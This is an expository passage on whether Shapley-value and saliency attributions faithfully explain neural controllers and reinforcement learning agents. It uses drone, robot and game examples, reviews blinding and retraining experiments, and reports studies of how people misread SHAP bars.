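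Researchers who study language models call an explanation mechanistically faithful if its internal steps match the network's own, and not only its results. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced parts of a language model with components that are easier to interpret. They warn that such a replacement can reproduce the original values accurately through different steps. The direct network would be a replacement of this kind for the forecasting network, with no error in its output. To test for this problem, Ameisen and colleagues alter features in the original model and check whether the effects match the replacement's predictions.

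Interventions also have weaknesses. Holding one hidden value fixed while the others change can put the network in an internal state that never occurs in flight, which is the same problem that spliced readings cause. A network may also have a second route to the same output, so blocking one unit changes little even though the network normally relies on it. The quantity of interest may also be spread over many units, in which case the engineer has to find the right combination before holding it fixed.

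These difficulties are manageable in a small controller. The Cessna's elevator network has only ten hidden units, so there are 1,024 subsets of units to hold at their trim values. Testing them all in one flight state would take about 7 milliseconds at the speed assumed above. An engineer could repeat this in hundreds of states to find out which units the elevator command depends on, and whether it depends on the same units near the stall.

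## Do the attributions show which readings the controller's success depends on?

Feature attributions divide a single action among the readings, but a controller succeeds or fails over thousands of actions, each of which changes the readings it receives next. A reading can therefore have a small share in every action and still be vital to the controller's success.

Consider a controller for the drone that computes

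$$u = 2e - 0.2w,$$

which reacts to the climb rate only a fifth as strongly as controller A does. Suppose each unit of thrust changes the climb rate by 1 metre per second every second. If the drone starts at rest a metre below its target, it swings above and below the target, and the swings halve about every 7 seconds. With a baseline at rest on target, the attributions of the height error are on average about seven times as large as those of the climb rate.

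The climb rate has small attributions, so an engineer might wrongly conclude that the drone could manage without it, but it is the reading that prevents a crash. If it sticks at 0, the controller computes $u = 2e$ and the drone's swings up and down never die down. If the motors also respond a twentieth of a second late, which the drone can tolerate while both readings work, the swings grow until it hits the ground. If the height error sticks at 0 instead, the controller computes $u = -0.2w$, and a drone at rest a metre too low stays there.

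### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Beechey and colleagues separate three things people may want to explain about a trained agent. Behaviour is the action it takes. Outcome is what follows from the action, usually the return, which is the total reward the agent goes on to collect. Prediction is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or an observer. Many training algorithms produce such an estimate using a second network called the value function.

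The Shapley formula is the same for all three, but the characteristic function differs:

| Target | $v(S)$, with only the readings in $S$ known |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The average action, or action probability, over visited states that share those readings |
| Outcome | The expected return from this state if the agent uses only those readings whenever it is in this state, and all its readings everywhere else |
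| Prediction | The average estimated return over visited states that share those readings |

Completeness holds in each case, but the meaning of a zero sum differs. For an outcome, it means that the agent's expected return would be the same if it had no readings in that state.

The self-driving car that follows road signs shows how far the three can diverge. Each turn costs it 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10. From the first junction the return is 8 whichever way the car turns, because both routes take two turns. From the second junction the correct turn gives 9, but the wrong one takes the car off the map and gives −1, so a car that turned at random would expect 4. Under the conditional rule, the sign's direction and distance share the credit equally, and each receives:

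| Target | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn the car makes) | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome (return) | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect the return. The sign still lowers the estimated return, because the car sees it only when there is still far to go.

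In Tic-Tac-Toe, attributions for the outcome can differ greatly from attributions for the prediction. Beechey and colleagues consider an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and the expected return is 0 from every position. In one position, the agent loses unless it marks the bottom-centre square. All nine squares get a prediction attribution of zero, because the expected return averages to 0 over any set of positions. The opponent's two marks get the highest outcome attributions, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block the winning move.

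A reading can also help the agent while lowering the estimate. In a small version of Mastermind, the code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA. This clue has positive attributions for the next guess and for the return. Its attribution for the prediction is negative because a clue of 0 would have been better, leaving only BB.

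Even outcome attributions do not directly show what would happen if a reading were missing. In another example from Beechey and colleagues, an agent moves optimally around a grid of five squares, using two coordinates, $x$ and $y$. From one square, the expected return is 7 with both coordinates, 7 with only $x$, 6.5 with only $y$ and 6.83 with neither. The attribution of $y$ is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(6.5 - 6.83) + (7 - 7)\bigr] \approx -0.17.$$

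The agent's return would still be 7 without $y$, even though $y$ has a negative value. That value comes entirely from the case where $x$ is missing, in which adding $y$ makes the agent more likely to confuse its square with a neighbouring one that calls for a different move.

Several earlier studies applied SHAP to the value function. Beechey and colleagues point out that this explains the function's prediction, with missing readings filled in from their marginal distribution, and that reading it as an explanation of behaviour risks misunderstanding the agent. In Tic-Tac-Toe, that reading would imply that the agent ignores the whole board. The mistake is easy to make because explanations of prediction and behaviour sometimes agree. In a dice game where the agent may re-roll either die, a die's prediction attribution is negative exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. *Explaining Reinforcement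 Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) had already criticised earlier uses of Shapley values and proposed attributions for an agent's performance.

The SHAP studies of the simulated car and the robot arm explained the controllers' actions, so their attributions do not show which readings help the car save energy or the arm move the lever to its target.

Outcome attributions come closer to answering that question, but their definition suits board games better than controllers because it removes information in only one state, and a drone almost never returns to exactly the same state. Suppose controller A, $u = 2e - w$, issues 100 commands a second and loses the height error for one command, when $e = 1$ and $w = 2$. Setting that reading to its baseline changes the output from 0 to −2 for a hundredth of a second, which changes the climb rate by 0.02 metres per second.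 The next command uses both readings again. Every outcome attribution would therefore be close to zero, even though a height sensor that failed for the whole flight would leave the drone at the wrong height.

Outcome attributions also take a lot of computation. Explaining behaviour can reuse the controller's recorded outputs, but explaining an outcome requires working out the return under a changed policy. Beechey and Şimşek note that doing this separately for every state and every set of known readings means solving $2^n$ problems per state, where $n$ is the number of readings. FastSVERL instead trains one network to estimate all these returns, with the state to explain and the known readings as extra inputs. Beechey and colleagues leave outcome attributions for continuous actions, such as thrust, to future work.

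### Blinding a controller to one reading

A more direct test is to remove a reading for the whole task and see how much worse the controller does. Engelhardt and colleagues did this in the same six simulated tasks they used to measure how many background states SHAP needs.

They scored each reading's importance as its average absolute SHAP value over 1,000 states, scaled by how much each output normally varies and averaged over the outputs. Then they replaced one of the controller's readings at a time with its average, ran 100 episodes and recorded the average return. If success depends most on the readings with the highest importance, replacing those readings should lower the return most, and the correlation between importance and return should be close to −1.

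| Task | Readings | Average return with all readings | Correlation between importance and return after blinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 354 | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 279 | −0.83 |
| Walker | 17 | 4,470 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | 5,967 | −0.56 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 12,098 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3,660 | −0.04 |

We should expect some correlation whenever a controller ignores some of its readings, because an ignored reading has an importance of 0 under marginal filling and replacing it cannot change the return. The main test is whether, among the readings the controller uses, those that affect the actions more also affect the return more. For the half-cheetah, importance accounts for only 28% of the variation in return. Each correlation also uses only one point per reading, so the lunar lander's is based on eight points and has a rough 95% interval from −0.30 to −0.97.

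In the more complex tasks, losing a low-ranked reading often hurt performance more than losing a high-ranked one. Engelhardt and colleagues watched recordings of episodes in which a controller did badly without a low-ranked reading. In every one, the robot either fell over (the ant landed on its back, for example) or left the range of states the simulation allows, which ended the episode early. These readings seem to keep the robot upright, much as the climb rate keeps the drone from swinging out of control.

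Hopper, a one-legged robot, is the extreme case. Its return fell drastically, and by almost the same amount, whichever reading was missing. The correlation between importance and return is near zero because the returns barely differ. The scores would still mislead an engineer, because they rank some readings above others although the controller needs all of them.

Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that such breakdowns are more likely in machines that can fail suddenly, and that SHAP's inability to handle interactions between readings may contribute. The drone with the controller $u = 2e - 0.2w$ shows that instability alone can cause them. Its controller is linear, so the readings do not interact and the attributions are exact, but the attributions still rank the readings in the wrong order of importance for avoiding a crash.

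Removing several readings together often caused a complete breakdown, even when removing any one of them had little effect. This is likely because some readings can substitute for each other. Suppose a drone has two altimeters, which give height errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the controller computes $u = e_1 + e_2 - w$, where $w$ is the climb rate. If one height error sticks at 0, the drone still returns to its target, with a gentler correction. If both stick at 0, the drone levels off at whatever height it has reached. An engineer who removed every reading that had little effect when removed alone would therefore remove both altimeters.

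Testing pairs is feasible for a small controller. A drone state of 17 numbers has 136 pairs, so running 100 simulated flights for each pair requires 13,600 flights. If each flight lasts a minute at 100 commands a second, and the network computes each command in 7 microseconds, all the commands take about ten minutes to compute, plus simulation time.

An average return can also hide differences between episodes. When the controller for Swimmer, a snake-like robot, did not receive the angle of the front tip, episodes went either very well or very badly. The rear joint has to move to the opposite side from the tip. The controller still received the tip's rate of rotation, but this is zero at both ends of the swing, so the controller could not determine which side the tip was on. The robot swam well if the joint moved the right way and came to a standstill if it didn't.

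Engelhardt and colleagues found a significant correlation in most of the tasks and conclude that SHAP is "a valuable XAI [explainable AI] tool" for controllers with several continuous outputs, though they advise caution in interpreting the importance scores. Their conclusion is reasonable if engineers use the scores to decide which readings to examine first. But it is too favourable if they use them to decide which sensors need no backup, because the exceptions to the correlation are the cases in which the robot falls over.

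The experiment tested averages of absolute attributions, not single explanations. Reversing every sign, so that the drone's (+2, −2) became (−2, +2), would not change any of the importance scores or correlations, so the results are no evidence that the attributions for a given action have the right signs. Engelhardt and colleagues considered explaining the return of a whole episode instead of the action, but left this to future work because it takes more computation.

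### What the controller uses and what the task needs

Blinding shows which readings a trained controller relies on, but the task may not require all of them. To test this for Hopper, Engelhardt and colleagues trained new controllers with one reading fixed at 0 from the start. None matched the original controller's return of about 3,660, but most reached around 3,000 or more. The exceptions were the controllers trained without the thigh angle, the torso angle or the foot's rate of rotation. So although the original controller failed when any one of its 11 readings was blinded, a controller can learn to do fairly well without any one of eight of them.

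Retraining gave a similar result for a simulated spacecraft that has to inspect 99 points. In *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices On Training Reinforcement Learning* (2025), controllers trained with only position and velocity inspected every point in more than three quarters of runs and missed one point in the others. Adding sensors improved the best result. *MARG* (2025) compares six sets of readings for a legged robot that crosses gaps, stones and balance beams. With the set that lacked body velocity, the robot stalled instead of keeping to the commanded 0.9 metres per second. Neither comparison used attributions, but both directly measured how success depends on the available readings.

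Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, combined attributions with retraining. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to recover its balance, trot and bound, using nine kinds of reading with 64 numbers in total. Integrated Gradients assigned about 80% of the importance to four kinds: joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity. Controllers trained on these four alone performed about as well as those trained on all nine, and also learned to pace and gallop. Without key readings, controllers performed significantly worse or were significantly less likely to learn the skill.

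This is good evidence that attributions can help engineers choose sensors for a new controller. It does not show that the original controller could lose the other five kinds of reading during a run, since the new controllers had learned to work without them. The nine kinds also overlap. Foot positions, for instance, largely follow from the joint positions and the body's orientation, so a low-ranked reading may contain information that the task requires but that other readings also provide.

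Yu and colleagues also found that the importance of each reading changed during a movement. While the robot was recovering its balance, the direction of gravity mattered most as the body flipped over, and the joint positions mattered most once it was standing. An engineer could not use an average over the whole movement to determine which sensor failure is most dangerous at a given moment.

Training also partly determines how much a controller depends on a reading. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field for fusion research. In each training episode, they replaced a random share of the 114 magnetic sensor readings with their averages, the same substitution that Engelhardt and colleagues used for blinding. They then tested the controllers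 in simulation without the 33 sensors that had been out of use in real experiments. The average error in the plasma's shape was 5.4 centimetres for the controller trained with 10% of sensors missing and 4.1 centimetres for the one trained with 30% missing. A controller trained with exactly those 33 sensors missing had an average error of 3.4 centimetres.

Sorokin and colleagues also ranked the sensors and kept only the top ones. For the controller trained at 30%, this worked substantially better than keeping randomly chosen sensors once at least 58 remained, with an error of 5.7 centimetres compared with 8.1. When few sensors remained, no choice of them made the controller trained at 10% work well. The controllers trained at 50% and 70% did best with some of the 114 sensors removed, perhaps because the least important ones acted as noise.

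The result supports ranking sensors in general, but supports attributions of actions only indirectly. Sorokin and colleagues ranked sensors by their effect on a side output of the network, its estimate of the error in the plasma's shape, and not by their effect on the commands to the magnets. They also used plain slopes rather than SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

### Explaining an action by its consequences

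Even a correct list of influential readings may not tell an operator why an action was sensible. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) illustrates this with a video-streaming controller that chooses the picture quality for the next few seconds. Its reward rises with quality and falls with changes in quality and with stalling.

Patel and colleagues compared two moments with similar recent histories. The controller chose medium quality at the first and high quality at the second. An operator might ask why it preferred medium to high at the first moment, and why it acted differently at the second. They applied LIME, which fits a linear model. The top features were the same for both actions at both moments (recent transmission times, recent sizes of the video segments and the amount of video already downloaded), so the explanations answered neither question.

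Patel and colleagues expect other feature-based methods to fail in the same way, but they did not test SHAP. Because of completeness, the SHAP attributions for high quality would have different totals at the two moments, since the controller favoured high quality at only one of them and the baseline probability is the same for both. An operator could then look for the readings responsible for the difference. But learning that it came from, say, the transmission times would still not explain why slower transmission calls for lower quality.

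CrystalBox explains an action by its expected consequences. It splits the expected return $Q$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ into the parts of the reward:

$$Q(s,a) = Q_{\text{quality}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{change}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{stalling}}(s,a).$$

These parts also add up to a total, but each is assigned to a consequence instead of a reading. Patel and colleagues train a separate neural network to predict these parts from recorded network conditions, without changing the controller. At the first moment, it predicted that high quality would cause enough extra stalling to outweigh the better picture. At the second, it predicted no such penalty, so high quality had the higher return.

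On recordings not used in training, these predictions were more accurate than two alternatives that simulated sampled futures. The predictions took less than 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 for the alternatives. Patel and colleagues also show how an operator could use the predictions to find that the penalty for stalling is too large, if the controller keeps lowering the quality to avoid stalls when conditions look good. They did not test whether the predictions helped real operators understand the controller better.

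Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem with Shapley values in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. An earlier method, SILVER, built a simple copy of a policy by assuming that states with similar Shapley values lead to the same action. Qian and colleagues argue that this works for two actions but not for a game like Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine, because one state can lie close to the typical Shapley values of several actions. They therefore run the original policy on such states and record its actions.

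CrystalBox, by contrast, can show that the controller avoids high quality because of stalling, but not which readings the controller depends on to avoid stalling. Patel and colleagues suggest combining their predictions with feature-based methods. Applying SHAP to the predicted stalling would explain a prediction, in Beechey and colleagues' terms, by showing which readings make stalling look likely. An operator would still have to withhold each reading from the controller to find out which ones it depends on.

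## Why do intuitive attributions mislead people?

People tend to accept an explanation of a controller when it matches what they would have done themselves. A trained network may work differently, so an explanation that looks natural can be false.

Suppose training goes wrong and produces the controller $u = w - 2e$, which pushes the drone down when it is too low. At $e = 1$, $w = 2$ it outputs 0, as controller A ($u = 2e - w$) does. With a drone at rest on target as the baseline, the true attributions for the faulty controller are −2 for the height error and +2 for the climb rate. An engineer shown these alongside a made-up explanation of (+2, −2) would probably prefer the made-up one, because it describes how a drone should fly. Both pairs sum to zero, so checking the sum would not show which one is false.

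Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood a model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. Their approval measures plausibility instead. Comparing attributions with answers that people prepared in advance has the same flaw, because those answers describe how to do the task well, while a faithful method must also explain a model's mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg list the paper that introduced SHAP among those that confuse faithfulness with plausibility.

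They also reject a subtler test, whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it. They imagine a program that highlights words to explain its answers about a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers explained by highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the program reached its answers.

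This argument applies only to judging an explanation by looking at it. An engineer can still test a specific claim by running the controller, and the result is evidence whether or not the claim seemed natural.

### What the bars suggest

SHAP software usually draws attributions as bars or arrows, and one of its standard charts is called a force plot. The comparison with forces is misleading. If two ropes pull a post equally hard in opposite directions and someone cuts one, the other still pulls as hard as before. Controller D, $u = ew^2 - 2w$, has Shapley values of +2 and −2 at $e = 1$, $w = 2$, but setting the climb rate $w$ to 0 leaves the thrust at 0 rather than +2.

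Bars in opposite directions also look like arguments for and against an action. The researchers who studied the robot arm, for example, took seven negative attributions out of eight to mean that most of the situation favoured a closed gripper. But a network can produce attributions with opposite signs without weighing one reading against another, and the forecasting network does.

Finally, when attributions sum exactly to a network's output, the match looks like proof that they are correct. Van Zijl treated this match as a check on the SHAP values for the Cessna network, although completeness guarantees it.

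The table lists some conclusions that people might draw from controller A's attributions of (+2, −2) if they knew only that these are Shapley values with a baseline at rest on target.

| Conclusion | True of controller A? | Does it follow from the attributions? |
|---|---|---|
| The action equals the baseline action. | Yes | Yes |
| Averaged over both orders, learning the height error adds 2 units of thrust. | Yes | Yes |
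| A drone just as low but not climbing would get 2 more units of thrust. | Yes | No. Controller D's thrust would not change. |
| A slightly lower drone would get more thrust. | Yes | No. Controller B would give it less. |
| A metre of height error has as much effect as a metre per second of climb. | No | No. The climb rate is twice as far from its baseline. |
| The network computes two opposing terms and adds them. | Only for the direct network | No. The forecasting network has the same attributions. |
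| The drone needs both sensors to hold its height. | Yes | No. The attributions describe one action, not a flight. |

Five of the seven conclusions are true of controller A, but only two follow from its attributions. This may be how people get into the habit of over-reading the bars. Many controllers are close to linear in ordinary flight, so people who over-read will often be right, and they get no warning when they reach a controller for which the same reading is wrong.

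### Experts misread attributions too

Beechey and colleagues, who developed Shapley values for reinforcement learning, once explained a result that was the wrong way round. Their 2023 paper analysed an agent that drives a taxi around a small grid to collect and deliver a passenger. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 10 for trying to pick up or drop off the passenger in the wrong place, and gains 20 for a successful delivery. It observes the taxi's coordinates ($x$ and $y$), the passenger's location and the destination.

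In one position, with the taxi on its way to the passenger, they reported that $y$ contributed much more than $x$ to the expected return. They had a good explanation. An agent that knows $x = 4$ but not $y$ could be in any of five squares, and in one of them the right action is to pick up the passenger. Learning $y$ removes the risk that the agent tries this in the wrong square and loses 10 points.

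In 2025, Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the two contributions, and $x$ actually contributes more than $y$. They say their original account was partly right but considered only some combinations of readings. With four readings, the Shapley value of $y$ averages its effect over eight sets of other readings, and the story about the wrong pick-up applies only to the sets that include $x$.

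The corrected result is just as easy to explain. The taxi is already in the passenger's column, so learning $x$ tells the agent that it only has to drive south. A reader who found the first explanation convincing would probably find this one convincing too. Since people can find a sensible reason for either order, finding one is very weak evidence that the order is right.

Engelhardt and colleagues also warn that people who plot SHAP values over time can mistake an abrupt change in a feature's attribution for a drastic change in its importance. Their example is Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot that moves by turning two joints. In the plot for one joint, the attribution of the tip's sideways velocity switches abruptly between large positive and large negative values at around the 10th and 25th time steps.

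The action jumped, so at least one SHAP value had to jump with it, because the values must add up to the action minus its average. Engelhardt and colleagues correctly interpret the velocity as making a large contribution throughout, with the same sign as the action.

The same effect can occur in a drone whose controller outputs +1 below its target height, −1 above it, and 0 on target. As the drone drifts up past the target, the attribution to the height error jumps from +1 to −1, though the control rule and the size of the attribution are the same before and after.

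### Agreement with intuition as evidence

Some studies of controllers treat a natural-looking explanation as evidence that the method works. Liessner and colleagues trained a network to drive a simulated car. They plotted each reading along a test route and coloured it by its SHAP value, red where the reading raised the car's acceleration and blue where the reading lowered it. They found that the contributions "can be logically explained given some domain knowledge" and concluded that SHAP helps to explain the agent's decisions.

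Several of their interpretations sound like good driving. One is that the car tries to keep to a particular average speed, because low speeds are generally red and high speeds blue. But any controller that accelerates less as the car goes faster would produce this pattern. If acceleration falls steadily with speed, the colour changes at exactly the average speed in the background data, whatever the car's target speed. Using background data from slower journeys would move the colour change to a lower speed, even with the same controller.

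Liessner and colleagues also conclude that the speed limit after next matters little to the agent, because the two readings that describe it are mostly grey. A human driver would expect the same. But on this route, the distance to that limit stayed at 150 metres, the maximum range of the sensor. They built the explanation from the states of the same run, so the background value was presumably 150 metres as well. A reading that equals its background value gets an attribution of zero, however strongly the controller depends on it.

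They also apply a lopsided standard. They say that if the agent accelerated more at very high speeds, this would be a strong sign of misbehaviour. So they treat attributions that agree with expert knowledge as evidence for SHAP, and attributions that disagree as evidence of a fault in the controller, which means no result could count against SHAP.

Beechey and colleagues also appeal to intuition repeatedly in their 2023 paper, with more justification. In one example, a grid of a few squares, the best move is always north, so knowing the agent's coordinates cannot improve its return. They expected contributions of zero, and their method gave zero. Their intuition came from working out the answer by hand from a known policy, so it was a real test of the calculation. The taxi task had too many combinations to work through, and similar reasoning ended up supporting the swapped numbers.

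### Saliency maps of Atari agents

Researchers had already met this problem with saliency maps. These maps are not complete attributions, but their history is relevant because it shows what happened when someone tested the explanations researchers had based on them.

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims using saliency maps as evidence about how an agent behaves. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. They backed only 3 of the claims with further experiments.

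Atrey and colleagues tested such claims by training agents on two Atari games, using versions that let them change the state of play directly. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a good tactic is to open a tunnel through the wall so the ball reaches the top layers. The map strongly highlighted a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The highlighting also changed when the researchers mirrored the ball, paddle and bricks together. The agent may still aim at some tunnels, but the map was not evidence that it had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

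The other game was Amidar, in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. Enemies near the player seemed to be highlighted more, as one would expect of an agent that watches out for danger. Over 1,000 frames, two of the five enemies showed a statistically clear relation between distance and highlighting, but both relations were weak and in opposite directions. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, distance had almost no effect on the highlighting, contrary to the impression they had from watching the game.

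Atrey and colleagues also noticed that the map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure, even though a good player doesn't need to read the score. When they fixed the displayed score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, the agent collected less reward, often because it died early. The loss was greatest when the numbers no longer changed in a steady order. The displayed score therefore did affect the agent, whereas the more intuitive explanation about enemies had failed.

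Even then, the map did not show how much the score mattered. The highlighting stayed nearly the same under all four changes, although the effect on the agent's reward varied widely. The correlation between the changes in reward and highlighting ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

### What people read into SHAP bars

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested whether people notice what SHAP bars leave out. They trained a network to score applications for a higher credit card limit from six facts about the applicant. They then interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning, and asked them about an applicant who scored 31.

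All nine could tell from the SHAP bars which features had the biggest impact and whether each had raised or lowered the score. Four also used the sign and size of a bar to predict what would happen if the feature's value increased. One reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be low and the applicant should raise them. The same inference fails for controller B, where the height error has a positive attribution but increasing the error lowers the thrust.

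More information did not reliably help. Xuan and colleagues showed participants the SHAP bars with two other kinds of explanation, which together contained the answers to all the questions. Many people stuck with the explanation they found most intuitive. They took another explanation as confirmation if it seemed consistent with their favorite, and some ignored it if it seemed to contradict their favorite. A chatbot that supplied the right explanation for each question did not reliably correct them either, because it didn't explain why their first reading was wrong.

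An online experiment measured the problem in 316 people. Half of them saw SHAP bars and half saw curves of how the score changes with one feature. Each person answered ten questions, six of which the explanation could not settle, and every question offered the answer "cannot tell from this explanation". Of three groups, the first saw only the explanation and a short note about it. The second could also question a chatbot before the test, and it pointed out when the explanation could not answer their questions. For the third, the chatbot also supplied an explanation that could. Nobody had the chatbot during the test.

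| Group, with SHAP bars | Correct when the bars gave the answer | Correct when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bars and note only | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that stated the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also gave another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

People who had talked to a chatbot did better on the questions that could be answered from the bars. They would have done worse on these if they had only learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. The result suggests that a drone's display should state next to the bars that they do not show what would happen at another height, and should plot thrust against height error for anyone who wants to know. Even with the best version of the chatbot, people failed to recognise about a third of the questions that could not be answered from the bars.

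The test could also mark a correct belief about the network as wrong, for example if someone answered from general knowledge that a better payment record raises the score. The experiment therefore measures whether people recognise the limits of an explanation, not how often they form false beliefs about the model.

Professional experience does not remove the problem. Xuan and colleagues cite Kaur and colleagues (2020), who found that data scientists widely misused interpretability tools, and Chromik and colleagues (2021), who found that people mistook explanations of single cases for descriptions of the whole model. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One expert thought SHAP plots made the model understandable, while two thought they might mislead. Another said customers who didn't understand the plots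 could still use them to contest a decision, because they would know where to inquire further.

People's own sense of understanding is also a poor guide. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The researchers had designed the AI's rule, so they knew which part of each curve determined its class. Each participant saw highlighted regions that overlapped that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more curves.

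Participants' predictions were less accurate when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was 100% correct, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. Participants' ratings of the explanations and of their own understanding correlated with their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests a problem with using ratings to evaluate explanations, because a high rating indicates understanding only if the explanation is correct, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

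Baer and colleagues used highlighted regions rather than signed numbers with a fixed total, and neither experiment involved a controller. Systematic evidence on how explanation methods perform with people is scarce, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), which studied 37 people working with a fraud-detection system. An engineer who designs flight controllers would probably avoid some of the mistakes that bank customers make. But the engineer also has stronger expectations about how a drone should fly, which make it easier to construct a convincing story about the attributions.

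### Plausible attributions as hypotheses

Attributions can still be useful, because even an unreliable explanation can suggest something worth testing. Researchers thought of tampering with the score in Amidar only because the map highlighted it. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing such ideas in a fixed form that states what is highlighted, what the agent has therefore learned to recognise, and what it does as a result. This makes it harder to propose an idea that no experiment could refute. For example, one claim in their survey was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would refute this.

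In Minesweeper, one attribution held up when checked against the board. Beechey and colleagues trained an agent and found that, in one position, the attributions for both its action and its return were highest on the square it had just opened. Many squares help to locate one of the two mines, but only the number on this square settles where the other one is. Anyone who knows the rules can confirm this without computing a Shapley value, so it is an independent reason to think the attributions picked out the right square.

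Beechey and colleagues' other check on this agent is less convincing. They tested whether unopened squares with mines lower the return because seeing such a square makes the agent more likely to open it, and they counted the positive attributions for opening these squares as support for this explanation.

But the rules of the game guarantee that an unopened square's attribution for the probability of opening that same square cannot be negative. Take an unopened square $i$ and any set $S$ of other squares that the agent can see. Let $v(S)$ be the average probability of opening $i$ over all visited positions that match $S$, and let $p$ be the share of those positions in which $i$ is still unopened. In the rest, the probability of opening $i$ is zero, because the agent can choose only unopened squares. Therefore

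$$v(S) = p \, v(S \cup \{i\}) + (1 - p) \times 0 \le v(S \cup \{i\}).$$

Learning that the square is unopened can never lower the probability of opening it, whichever other squares are known. Its Shapley value is therefore zero or more for every possible agent, which guaranteed that the first half of the guess would hold.

Of the guess's two halves, only the claim that this is why the return falls could be wrong. In this game the agent loses 1 point if it hits a mine and nothing otherwise, so a lower expected return means a higher chance of hitting one. A researcher could test the claim by playing on from the same position many times, with the square visible to the agent and with it hidden, and counting how often the agent hits each mine. The claim would be supported if the extra losses came from the mine under that square, and refuted if they came from the other one.
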